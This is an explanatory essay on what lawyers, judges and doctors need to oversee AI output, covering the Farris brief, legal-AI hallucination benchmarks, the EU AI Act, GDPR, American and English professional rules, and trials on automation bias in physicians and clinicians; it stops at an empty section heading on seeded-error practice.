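# What professionals need in order to oversee AI: training, confidence, institutional support and the risk of gatekeepers

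## What does meaningful human oversight of AI require of a professional?

Meaningful human oversight of AI is review by a person who can detect a wrong AI output and has the power to change or reject it. Courts, regulators and employers rely on lawyers, judges, doctors and other professionals to provide it. The reviewer is the professional who checks an output before anyone files it or acts on it. Failures of this review are unusually public in law, because lawyers file their work in court and judges write down what they find in it.

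In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer had to file a brief in a criminal appeal before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit. A note by the law firm Reed Smith, *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*, reports that he told a staff member to upload the court documents to CoCounsel, a generative AI tool from Thomson Reuters, and have it write the first drafts. He did not check the result sufficiently, and the main brief misquoted earlier decisions and misstated what they held. He repeated the process for the reply brief. According to EDRM's *“Hallucinations” by West’s CoCounsel?*, he explained that he had never used the tool this way for an appeal brief and was otherwise unfamiliar with it. The court removed him from the appeal and denied him payment (State Bar of Michigan, *e-Journal Summary*, 2026).

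This kind of tool uses a language model, which is software trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It produces sentences about a precedent by the same process whether they are true or false, so a false one (a "hallucination") appears in the same confident legal prose as a true one.

### Presence, review and power

*Farris* had two humans in the loop, the staff member who ran the tool and the lawyer who was responsible for the result. The lawyer had the power to strike out any sentence or discard the whole draft, but he did not review the text well enough to know that it needed changing.

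A professional may also review an AI's output carefully but be unable to change it. Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company reads every AI recommendation closely and spots a bad one, but her software only lets her add a comment before the recommendation takes effect. Her careful review leaves the claimant no better off. A promise of "a human in the loop" may therefore guarantee only that someone is present. One has to establish separately whether that person reviews the output and whether she can change it.

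In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina held that a lawyer answers for the authorities in his brief "regardless of how they came to appear" there. This formal responsibility determines who takes the blame for an error, but it does not help the lawyer find it.

### Appropriate reliance and its two rates

A good reviewer accepts an AI tool's output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Researchers who study pilots, control-room staff and other users of automation call this appropriate reliance. A lawyer who rejects everything the tool writes gains nothing from it and throws out much correct work. The standard reference is a 2004 article by John Lee and Katrina See, "Trust in Automation". *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) applies the article's ideas to the duties of New York lawyers.

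Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, so a lawyer may distrust a tool and still file what it wrote to meet a deadline. They also say that a person's trust should match what the automation can do, function by function. A lawyer who has watched a tool summarise short contracts without error has learned very little about how well it will argue from a thousand-page trial record.

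Williams gives two rates that measure appropriate reliance for a given tool and task. The first is how often the reviewer accepts correct output, and the second, her catch rate, is how often she catches incorrect output. An example with invented numbers shows why both are necessary. An AI system drafts a brief containing 200 statements, of which 20 are wrong, and two reviewers check it independently.

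| Illustration | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements caught, of 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 30% |
| Correct statements accepted, of 180 | 171 | 180 |
| Acceptance of correct output | 95% | 100% |
| Statements left in the brief | 175 | 194 |
| Errors left in the brief | 4 (2.3%) | 14 (7.2%) |

Reviewer A made 187 correct decisions out of 200 and B made 186, yet B left more than three times as many errors in the brief. Someone who accepted everything without reading it would have made 180 correct decisions, so we learn little from a single accuracy figure when most of the output is correct. A's caution also has a drawback, since she must research nine sound statements again or do without them. Whether her caution is still worthwhile depends on the work, because a doctor who dismisses a correct warning may do more harm than a lawyer who drops a correct footnote.

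Both reviewers sign the same certificate. Williams points out that certification shows that a review took place, but not whether it was effective. Management statistics can even mislead. An employer who tracks the share of AI output that staff accept unaltered would see 97% for B and 87.5% for A, and might well conclude that B gets more out of the tool. Outside an experiment, neither reviewer would be told that there are 20 errors to find.

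### Errors on the page and errors off it

All 20 are errors of commission, meaning mistakes that are present in the output, such as an invented case. Some are much harder to catch than others. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the citation errors that judges had found in real filings into five kinds: a citation to a case that does not exist, a case name attached to another case's reference number, a wrong page number, a quotation that does not appear in the case, and a real case that does not support the point. A clerk with a database login can expose an invented case in a minute or two, but somebody has to read and understand a real case to find out that it does not support the point.

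Machine checkers are similarly uneven. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appellate briefs, added some real model-written errors, and had AI systems look for them. Their best system, an agent that ran on GPT-5 and could search legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors overall but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Its overall catch rate was far higher than reviewer A's. But false alarms were a problem, and Williams notes that the most sensitive detector in the study flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

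A statement can even carry a real, accurately printed citation and still be bad law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a stricter test: whether the cited authority supports the statement, given the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the proceedings and the standing of the source. Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found a clear example when they tested Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool. As LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) recounts, the tool presented a rule from *Arturo D.* as good law and cited in support the decision that had overruled it. A reviewer who checked only that the cited case existed would have passed the answer.

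An error of omission is different in kind because the output lacks something it should contain, such as a controlling precedent. Suppose two briefs are identical, but no court has ruled against the client's position in the first case, while the state's highest court did so last year in the second and the brief doesn't mention it. No reader can tell from the words alone which brief is sound. A specialist may well notice the gap, but only because she remembers the ruling. Anyone else has to redo the research that the tool was supposed to save. Williams cites a New York judge who identified the neglect of controlling appellate authority as a major problem in AI-generated filings.

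Williams concludes that a lawyer cannot fulfil the duty here by reviewing the output, even in principle. That seems right if review means only reading the output, but too strong if it includes comparing the output with something else. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) uses this kind of comparison. A deposition is sworn testimony that a witness gives before trial. Its transcript has a beginning and an end, so software can point a human checker to facts that the summary left out. The law on a disputed question has no such boundary, and a missing authority may be in a database that nobody thought to search.

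The illustration above therefore flatters both reviewers. A's 2.3% counts errors among the statements that remain in the brief, and an absent precedent is not among them. (Research on cockpits often uses "commission" and "omission" for the operator's own mistakes, following bad advice or missing a problem that the machine did not flag. Here the words describe the output.)

### Why checking a good tool is hard

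People miss even plainly visible errors that they have the means to find, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong. Experiments can test how strong this tendency is among professionals and whether training weakens it.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a short paper about people who operate industrial processes, the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that when engineers automate most of a job, they leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate and the tiring work of watching the machine. The operator no longer practises the skill daily, but must be ready to use it in the rare, serious moments when the automation fails. Bainbridge concluded that such an operator needs more training than before, though employers tend to conclude that less is needed.

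The argument applies only partly to law. As Williams observes, a lawyer, unlike an airline pilot, can examine the output before relying on it. There is no emergency, so she can spend an afternoon on a doubtful paragraph if her employer lets her. The point about lost practice applies better. A lawyer who learned what a holding is by reading hundreds of cases, and who now mostly reads summaries of them, is relying on an ability that her present work does little to maintain. Bainbridge's paper gives a reason not to assume that reviewers will need less expertise as the tools improve, though it does not prove that lawyers lose this ability or show how quickly they would.

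Newer AI tools also change what a professional has to check. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations into each document than older ones did, and drew on more obscure cases. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases. The median case it cited had over 500 later citations, compared with 105 for a GPT-4o model. An experienced lawyer may recognise a misdescribed landmark case at sight, but she has to look up an obscure one.

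### How often legal AI tools are wrong

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), an independent benchmark updated on 17 August 2026, tests AI models on legal research. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and listed the elements a correct answer must contain, an average of about nine per question. The models could search case law and the web before answering. Claude Opus 5, the best performer, supplied every required element on 55.29% of the tasks. It scored 90.58% when incomplete answers received partial credit.

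Both numbers describe the same performance, but a reviewer who hears only the second will badly misunderstand her job. Vals AI prefers the first because "a partially correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one", since it may read as sound while leaving out a critical point. The lists of required elements set out in advance what an answer should contain, which a reader of the output cannot do. Models did worst on questions that required them to reconcile conflicting authorities, where the pooled rate of complete answers was 20.7%, compared with 28.4% over all questions. They also wrote much longer answers than the lawyers, whose reference answers averaged 536 words, while one model averaged around 2,300.

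These results are limited because another language model does the grading, and because Vals AI tested general-purpose models with research tools attached, not the products that publishers sell to law firms.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, in which software retrieves passages from a legal text and a language model writes an answer from them. Commercial legal research tools use the same general design. The questions concerned the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code in French. Depending on the system and the text, between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support.

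The error rate looks very different depending on whether one counts claims or answers. On the data protection questions, the system with the lowest rate of bad claims got only 1.5% of its claims wrong. But its answers contained about 18 claims each, and one answer in five had at least one bad claim. Of those 30 answers, 15 had exactly one. A reviewer then has to find a single bad claim in a long answer that is otherwise fine, and a quick read feels adequate for such an answer. Das and colleagues also found high error rates on hand-written questions that contained a false legal assumption. A lawyer who starts from a mistaken premise may therefore receive an answer that repeats the mistake and cites sources for it.

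Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT to write the same 92 legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About a quarter of the citations from GPT-3.5 models were invented or mismatched. The rate fell to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These rates are lower bounds, because the researchers did not count real cases cited for things they do not say. The rise is good evidence against the assumption that each new model will need less checking than the last, though the study covers only one company's default models and none released in 2026.

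Error rates vary within a single document too. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found hallucinations in 66.9% of the references to precedents and 14.8% of the references to statutes in essays written by language models. A reviewer who spreads her attention evenly over such an essay spends much of it where errors are less likely.

Earlier measurements are still cited and should be cited with their dates. In 2024, Matthew Dahl and colleagues tested general-purpose chatbots on questions about federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, while Williams reports a range of 58% to 82%. Magesh and colleagues then tested commercial legal tools, which did better than GPT-4 but still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They fixed their set of over 200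 questions in advance and reviewed the answers by hand. The preprint, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), reports that Westlaw's tool answered 42% of the questions accurately. LLRX points out that the study does not cover CoCounsel, the tool in *Farris*, or Protégé, a rival tool from LexisNexis, both released in 2025.

A later test did not fill that gap. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that three legal products and ChatGPT scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy on legal research questions, while lawyers working without AI scored 71%. The publishers of the largest research platforms did not take part, which Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* also noted. A lawyer who wants to know how often her own research tool is wrong may therefore find only an old figure for its predecessor or a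 newer one for a different product.

### The capacity conditions as a claim to test

To catch errors of these kinds, a reviewer plausibly needs four things, which together make up the capacity conditions. The first two are subject knowledge and training in how the tools work and fail. The third is digital confidence, meaning the belief that she can use, question and overrule a digital tool. This belief may not match her skill. The fourth is institutional support, which consists of time, authority, tools, information about errors, and protection if she objects.

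Each of the four conditions sounds sensible, but that does not establish that they are necessary or sufficient. A condition is necessary if review fails without it, so it would count against a condition's necessity if reviewers who lack it still catch errors at a high rate. The conditions are sufficient if a reviewer who has all four will catch the errors, and errors missed by such reviewers would be evidence against this.

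Whether a reviewer needs subject knowledge probably depends on the type of error. A clerk with a database login can expose an invented case with hardly any subject knowledge. To spot a missing precedent, a reviewer must either know the field or have the time and skill to research it afresh. The lawyers who scored 71% in the Vals test presumably knew some law. Doing research is a different task from reviewing it, but their score is a reason not to assume that a professional qualification guarantees a high catch rate.

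*Farris* does not show which of these claims is right. The lawyer did not know the tool and did not check its work sufficiently, but another lawyer equally new to it might have compared every quotation with its source. Separating the conditions requires studies that vary one of them and measure which errors reviewers catch.

If these conditions are necessary for meaningful oversight and only some professionals have them, a competence divide will separate those who understand AI tools well enough to supervise them from those who do not. Some on the better-equipped side may become de facto gatekeepers, who decide how colleagues use or check AI because they have the skill or the access, although no one gave them that authority. Others may become sidelined professionals, who keep formal responsibility for a decision but have lost a real say in how the AI behind it is chosen, used or checked.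 The divide will matter much less if a simple routine check by an ordinary practitioner catches most of the serious errors.

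## What do laws and professional rules demand of the reviewer?

A rule can require a result from a reviewer, such as a brief without invented cases, and leave her to work out how to achieve it. It can also require someone else, usually her employer or the maker of the tool, to give her the training, authority or support she needs. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in requiring others to support the reviewer, but its strictest duties do not apply yet and will cover little of what private lawyers do. The rules that already apply to private lawyers mostly place duties on the person who signs the document.

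### What the EU AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The EU's 2024 AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them in their work. A software publisher is typically a provider, and a court, hospital or law firm that uses its product is a deployer. The heaviest duties apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and its fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do. She must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. She must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and halt it. The list covers both halves of meaningful oversight, but the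 provider only has to make these things possible, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The provider does not choose the overseer or set her workload.

Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to the four capacity conditions, omitting only digital confidence. However, the Act does not define "support", so it is unclear whether a reviewer could invoke it to get an extra hour for a difficult file.

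"Competence" has to mean more than skill with the software. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) uses a hiring example to make a related point. A provider tells an employer that its system treats a group fairly if the group's selection rate is at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The system then picks four of ten male applicants for interview and three of ten female applicants. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the output fails the provider's test, though selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer doesn't have to adopt that test, but she does have to consider EU discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics than on context, and she can't learn that from the software's manual.

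### Who controls the causes of automation bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and the provider controls the interface and the instructions. But psychological research also traces the bias to tiredness, workload, the difficulty of the task, training, accountability and the social setting, most of which the employer controls. Even if a provider put a clear warning on every screen, an employer could give the reviewer so many files that she had no time to act on it.

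Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty to enable awareness of automation bias as a duty to notify. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a notice that changes nobody's behaviour is not enough for that. They also read Articles 14 and 26(2) together as requiring deployers to enable awareness to the extent that they control the causes of the bias. This reading is sensible, but neither provision states it on its own. Reducing a reviewer's caseload may also weaken the bias without making her more aware of it, but the text mentions only awareness.

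The duty would be hard to enforce on either reading. A reviewer who accepts one bad output may have been biased, badly informed or unlucky, and it usually takes many decisions to tell which. Laux and Ruschemeier think the practical route is for an expert witness to examine the conditions of review, for example through time stamps that show how long the reviewer spent on each decision. They add that legal proceedings have no independent way to check a decision, since only another legal procedure can establish whether a judge decided correctly. This is true of a case's outcome, but much less so of the material that goes into it. Whether a precedent is invented doesn't depend on what an appeal court later decides, so a regulator could measure how often reviewers catch errors of that kind.

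A provider that fears liability for automation bias may design its system to encourage rejection, and reviewers may then discard too much correct output. This harms the deployer and may also harm the person whose case it is. Article 14 names only one bias, over-reliance, which Laux and Ruschemeier interpret as a possible choice to tolerate human error as long as decisions do not shift to machines. Of the two rates of appropriate reliance, the Act protects the catch rate but does not address how often reviewers accept correct output.

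### Which legal work counts as high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in fields including education, credit scoring, public services, asylum and law. Point 8(a) covers systems that judicial authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, but not purely administrative help, such as removing names from published judgments.

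*AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) concludes that legal AI systems are likely to count as high-risk because their outputs may affect fundamental rights. This is right for courts but too broad for law firms, because point 8(a) depends on who the user is. A judge's use of a system to research the law and apply it to the facts before her falls under point 8(a), but a barrister's use of it to do the same research for her argument does not, because she is not a judicial authority and does not act for one. The barrister's mistake may mislead the court just as badly, but the Act leaves it to the judge and the opposing side to find it.

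The provider's description of its product also matters, because the Act's definition of "intended purpose", reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), refers to the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A publisher that markets a research tool to judges therefore brings it into the category, while a similar tool marketed only to law firms probably stays out.

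Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a listed system from high-risk classification by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on the system's advice whatever the provider intended, and that no authority checks the provider's conclusion before the product goes on sale. Paul, Weiss reports in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on high-risk classification, which may clarify the boundary.

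### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). It postponed the rules for systems on the Annex III list, including those for courts, to 2 December 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS). Until then, a judge in the EU who checks the work of an AI research tool cannot rely on Article 26(2) to demand training or support.

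Article 4, on AI literacy, matters more to private practice because it applies to AI systems in every risk category. A law firm that gives its staff a drafting tool is a deployer, so it has a duty under this article. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The original text required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of literacy among staff. Under the new text, they must take measures "to support the development" of that literacy, but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

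The change may look larger than it is, because "to their best extent" was never a guarantee and the old text did not say what level was sufficient. But the old text did set a standard that an employer could fail to meet. If a firm's staff had taken a course and still believed that the tool looked up every case it cited, the firm would have had to explain how it had met that standard. Under the new wording, it can cite the course as evidence that it complied.

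The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the reasons in its eighth recital. Stakeholders had reported that a strict duty would not suit every organisation, and data indicated that it burdened smaller enterprises in particular. The recital calls AI literacy a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". The Commission and the member states must now help, and the Commission must publish practical examples of compliance. Examples for lawyers would be useful, because Gültekin-Várkonyi found nothing about legal AI in the collection of literacy practices that the Commission published in 2025.

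### Human involvement in data protection law

Data protection law already affects the reviewer's role indirectly, by protecting the people whom decisions affect. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An insurer that has a claims handler review each AI recommendation may therefore argue that the decision is no longer solely automated. But European data protection authorities have advised since 2018 that human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

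The Court of Justice of the EU tightened the test in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. A credit agency scored a loan applicant, and a lender then decided on the loan. Laux and Ruschemeier summarise the question as whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated score, even if a person at the lender had the power to decide otherwise. They infer that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make solely automated decisions under the GDPR. This could happen, for example, if a trained reviewer with full authority always followed the score in practice. *SCHUFA* concerned a score that passed from one company to another, so applying it to a reviewer inside a single organisation extends the judgment, though in a natural way. Laux and Ruschemeier also think it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision.

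The United Kingdom wrote a similar test into law in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone who assesses this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers may specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful. The test does not mention the reviewer's training or competence.

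Both laws depend on what the reviewer contributed, which is a better test than whether she was present. Neither directly requires her employer to train her, but an employer that doesn't may lose the argument that a human was involved. The laws are also of little help to the lawyer in *Farris*, because a brief is an argument to a court and doesn't itself decide anything about anyone.

### What American lawyers must do

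The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states have adapted, addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Lawyers must reasonably understand a tool's capabilities and limitations and must verify its output, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. As Williams explains, the opinion permits less verification when earlier testing gives the lawyer a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Lawyers may also draw on the expertise of others.

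This standard is reasonable, but it is difficult to meet with the tests a lawyer can run herself. Suppose she tries a tool on 20 short summaries, checks each one fully and finds no error. A tool that gets 14% of such summaries wrong would still pass this test about one time in twenty, if its errors were independent of each other. Twenty good results therefore do not rule out an error rate that few clients would accept. The test also depends on her being able to recognise an error.

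Williams argues that the duties depend on evidence that does not exist, and that legal institutions substitute procedure for it. His clearest example is a New York State Bar Association committee that, in its 2026 ethics guidance, conceded that independent studies and benchmarks were unavailable and questioned whether lawyers can supervise what they do not understand, but still told them to vet tools for "reliability, accuracy, and security." The advice to consult an expert has the same problem, because the expert has no settled body of evidence to rely on either. Williams somewhat overstates the lack of evidence, since Vals AI, Das and others have run tests, though these seldom cover a lawyer's own tool.

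Opinion 512 also requires lawyers who manage a firm to set clear policies on the use of generative AI, and supervisors to make sure that the lawyers and staff under them receive training. This helps an associate in a large firm, but a lawyer who practises alone is her own manager, supervisor and reviewer, so she must arrange her own training.

### New York's signature rule

New York has gone further and written a rule for filings. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the court rules from 1 June 2026. Under Part 161, courts should not prohibit lawyers and parties from using AI to prepare papers or require them to disclose its use. The duty to review is in a model rule in an appendix, which each court may adopt. The order encourages courts that want a rule on AI to adopt this one.

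Where a court has adopted the model rule, anyone who uses an AI tool for a filing, whether a lawyer or a person representing themselves, is "expected to understand that tool's capabilities and limitations". They must review the filing carefully and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Their signature certifies that they have done so and that the filing contains no such material. The court may sanction them if it finds otherwise.

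The certificate requires a lawyer to state that she reviewed the brief and that nothing in it is fabricated. The second statement is more demanding because she is promising a result, and to keep that promise she would have to catch every fabrication. This is achievable for invented cases, and the drafters of the model rule seem to have had that error in mind.

The certificate applies less clearly to the other errors, which take more legal knowledge to find. A real case that does not support the point is not obviously "fabricated or fictitious", and a missing precedent certainly is not. Other rules fill part of the gap. By signing, a lawyer also certifies that the paper contains no false material statement of fact and no frivolous legal argument, and she owes her client competent work. New York's conduct rules also forbid her to withhold controlling authority that she knows to be directly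 against her client, but they do not cover a lawyer who never heard of the ruling because her AI tool left it out.

Part 161 does not make anyone responsible for equipping the person who signs. The state's general conduct rules require law firms to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their lawyers comply, which is a duty to supervise. That duty does not expressly entitle an associate to a legal database subscription or to time to use it.

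### What the New York courts provide for their own staff

The same court system takes a different approach as an employer. The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers all judges and court employees. Everyone with computer access must complete an initial training course and continue training afterwards. Nobody may use generative AI for court work before finishing the initial course. The employer therefore has to offer training, though whether such courses raise catch rates is a separate question.

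The policy also restricts staff to products that the courts' technology division has approved. Under the policy, approval means a product is technologically safe, but it may still be unsuitable for a particular task, and a judge or supervisor may forbid its use for that task. The policy itself declares general-purpose AI programs unsuitable for legal research and writing, and it requires staff to verify whatever the AI features of established research platforms produce.

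The October 2025 list of approved products includes Microsoft's Copilot Chat, the free version of ChatGPT, and tools for programmers and translators, but no legal research product. Several of these tools could write a law clerk a memorandum on a point of law, but under the policy she should not use them for that. This guidance is clear, and more specific than anything Part 161 gives lawyers outside the courts. The policy requires "thorough" review without giving error rates for the approved tools or setting aside time for the work.

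### Leaders and firms in England and Wales

English judges have considered the responsibility of people other than the person who signed. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the Divisional Court considered two cases where lawyers had relied on authorities that did not exist. In one, a barrister at the start of her career cited five such cases in a homelessness claim. In the other, a solicitor relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities were not real. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them.

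The court added that guidance to lawyers was insufficient on its own. It said heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical and effective measures, and that in future hearings of this kind it would inquire whether they had. It also raised questions about the people who had trained and supervised the barrister. The judgment doesn't specify the measures, so a firm can't tell in advance whether a written policy and an annual seminar will be enough.

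The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, places duties on firms directly. Its code of conduct for firms requires them to ensure that their managers and employees are competent and keep their skills up to date, and to have an effective system for supervising clients' matters. These duties are general, so they also apply to work that staff do with AI. The regulator could use them to act against a firm that gives junior staff an AI drafting tool and leaves them to work out the risks.

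### Who must supply what

The table lists the conditions in each instrument and who is responsible for them. None of the provisions mentions digital confidence. None expressly gives the reviewer time or protects her if she objects, though a generous reading of "support" in Article 26(2) would include both. The mismatch is greatest under the New York model rule, where the signer must answer for the result and also acquire the necessary understanding herself.

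| Instrument | Conditions named | Who must supply them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4) (courts: from December 2027) | Ability to understand, interpret, override and stop the system; awareness of automation bias | Provider, through the system's design |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) (courts: from December 2027) | Competence, training, authority, support | Deployer |
| EU AI Act, Article 4, as amended | AI literacy, with no guaranteed level | Provider and deployer |
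| GDPR, Article 22, with regulators' guidance | Authority and competence to change the decision | Organisation that makes the decision |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful human involvement", with no stated level of skill | Organisation that makes the decision |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Understanding of the tool; policies and training | The lawyer for her own understanding; managers and supervisors for policies and training |
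| New York Part 161, model rule | Understanding of the tool | The lawyer or party who signs |
| New York courts' interim policy | Training, approved tools, power to forbid a use | Court system; supervisors for the power to forbid |
| Solicitors Regulation Authority, code for firms | Competence, up-to-date skills, supervision | Firm |
| *Ayinde v Haringey* | "Practical and effective measures", unspecified | Heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators |

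## Does training help professionals catch AI errors?

The rules that require training mostly don't specify its content. A law firm could give its staff a general course in AI literacy, warn them about automation bias, have them practise finding mistakes that a trainer has planted in AI output (seeded errors), or teach them more law. Researchers have tested some of these four kinds of training much more than others, almost always with doctors or people who run simulated machinery.

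### AI literacy courses

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial with physicians trained in AI literacy. The researchers ran the trial in Pakistan that summer and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants had each completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ChatGPT-4o recommendations that they could consult or ignore. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

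Three doctors scored the answers without knowing whether each physician had seen error-free or flawed recommendations. The scores covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, while those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

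These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If all six cases were equally hard and both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the physicians given the flawed set would have reached the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Bad advice can hardly have misled the rest, so its effect on those who read it was probably larger.

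The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by bad AI advice after 20 hours of AI training. The training may still have helped, since every participant had received it and an untrained group might have done much worse. Some of the 14-point gap may also reflect a lack of good advice rather than automation bias, because on the three altered cases one group received bad advice while the other received good advice. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a group of physicians who worked without AI.

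Related trials leave the same gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* involved 60 physicians, all of whom had taken the training beforehand. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested an addition to training. Its 72 AI-trained physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with clinically significant errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light based on the ratings of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light is a software feature, not training, but its success suggests that physicians still made avoidable mistakes after the course.

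### Warnings about automation bias

A warning is the easiest kind of training to give, and an experiment on knee injuries shows how well a fairly thorough one works. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each read the same 200 knee MRI scans twice, once with an AI system and once without, two weeks apart. They had to decide whether the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee, was torn. Beforehand, the researchers told the clinicians how accurate the system was, showed them examples of its right and wrong diagnoses, and stressed that they should not rely on it completely, particularly when it displayed low confidence.

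With the AI's help, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. But of the 290 errors they still made, 132 (45.5%) were on scans that the AI had misread and the same clinician had read correctly alone. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias. The share is high partly because the AI had helped eliminate most of the other errors. Clinicians corrected 833 wrong readings with its help, more than six for each one it led them to get wrong.

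The published breakdown of all 8,000 readings allows a rough calculation of both rates of appropriate reliance. When the AI was right, the clinicians were also right about 99% of the time. When it was wrong, on about 9% of the readings, they gave the correct diagnosis about 67% of the time, which is their catch rate. They had been right about 77% of the time on the same scans without AI, so the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points. That drop is a better measure of the harm than the 45.5%, because people who read the same scan twice do not always reach the same diagnosis. On the scans that the AI misread, the clinicians also changed about 60 wrong readings to right ones, with no help from the system.

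The warning does not seem to have worked well where it was most needed. The AI misled clinicians most often when the screen showed a confidence of only 25%, even though they had heard in advance that such diagnoses were unreliable. The warning may still have made them more careful, but the experiment cannot show whether it did, because everyone received it.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey were more pessimistic in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, their 2010 review of research on pilots and other operators. They concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The knee experiment supports this if "prevented" means eliminated altogether, but an experiment Manzey helped run two years before the review is evidence against the stronger claim that no training makes any difference.

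### Practice on seeded errors

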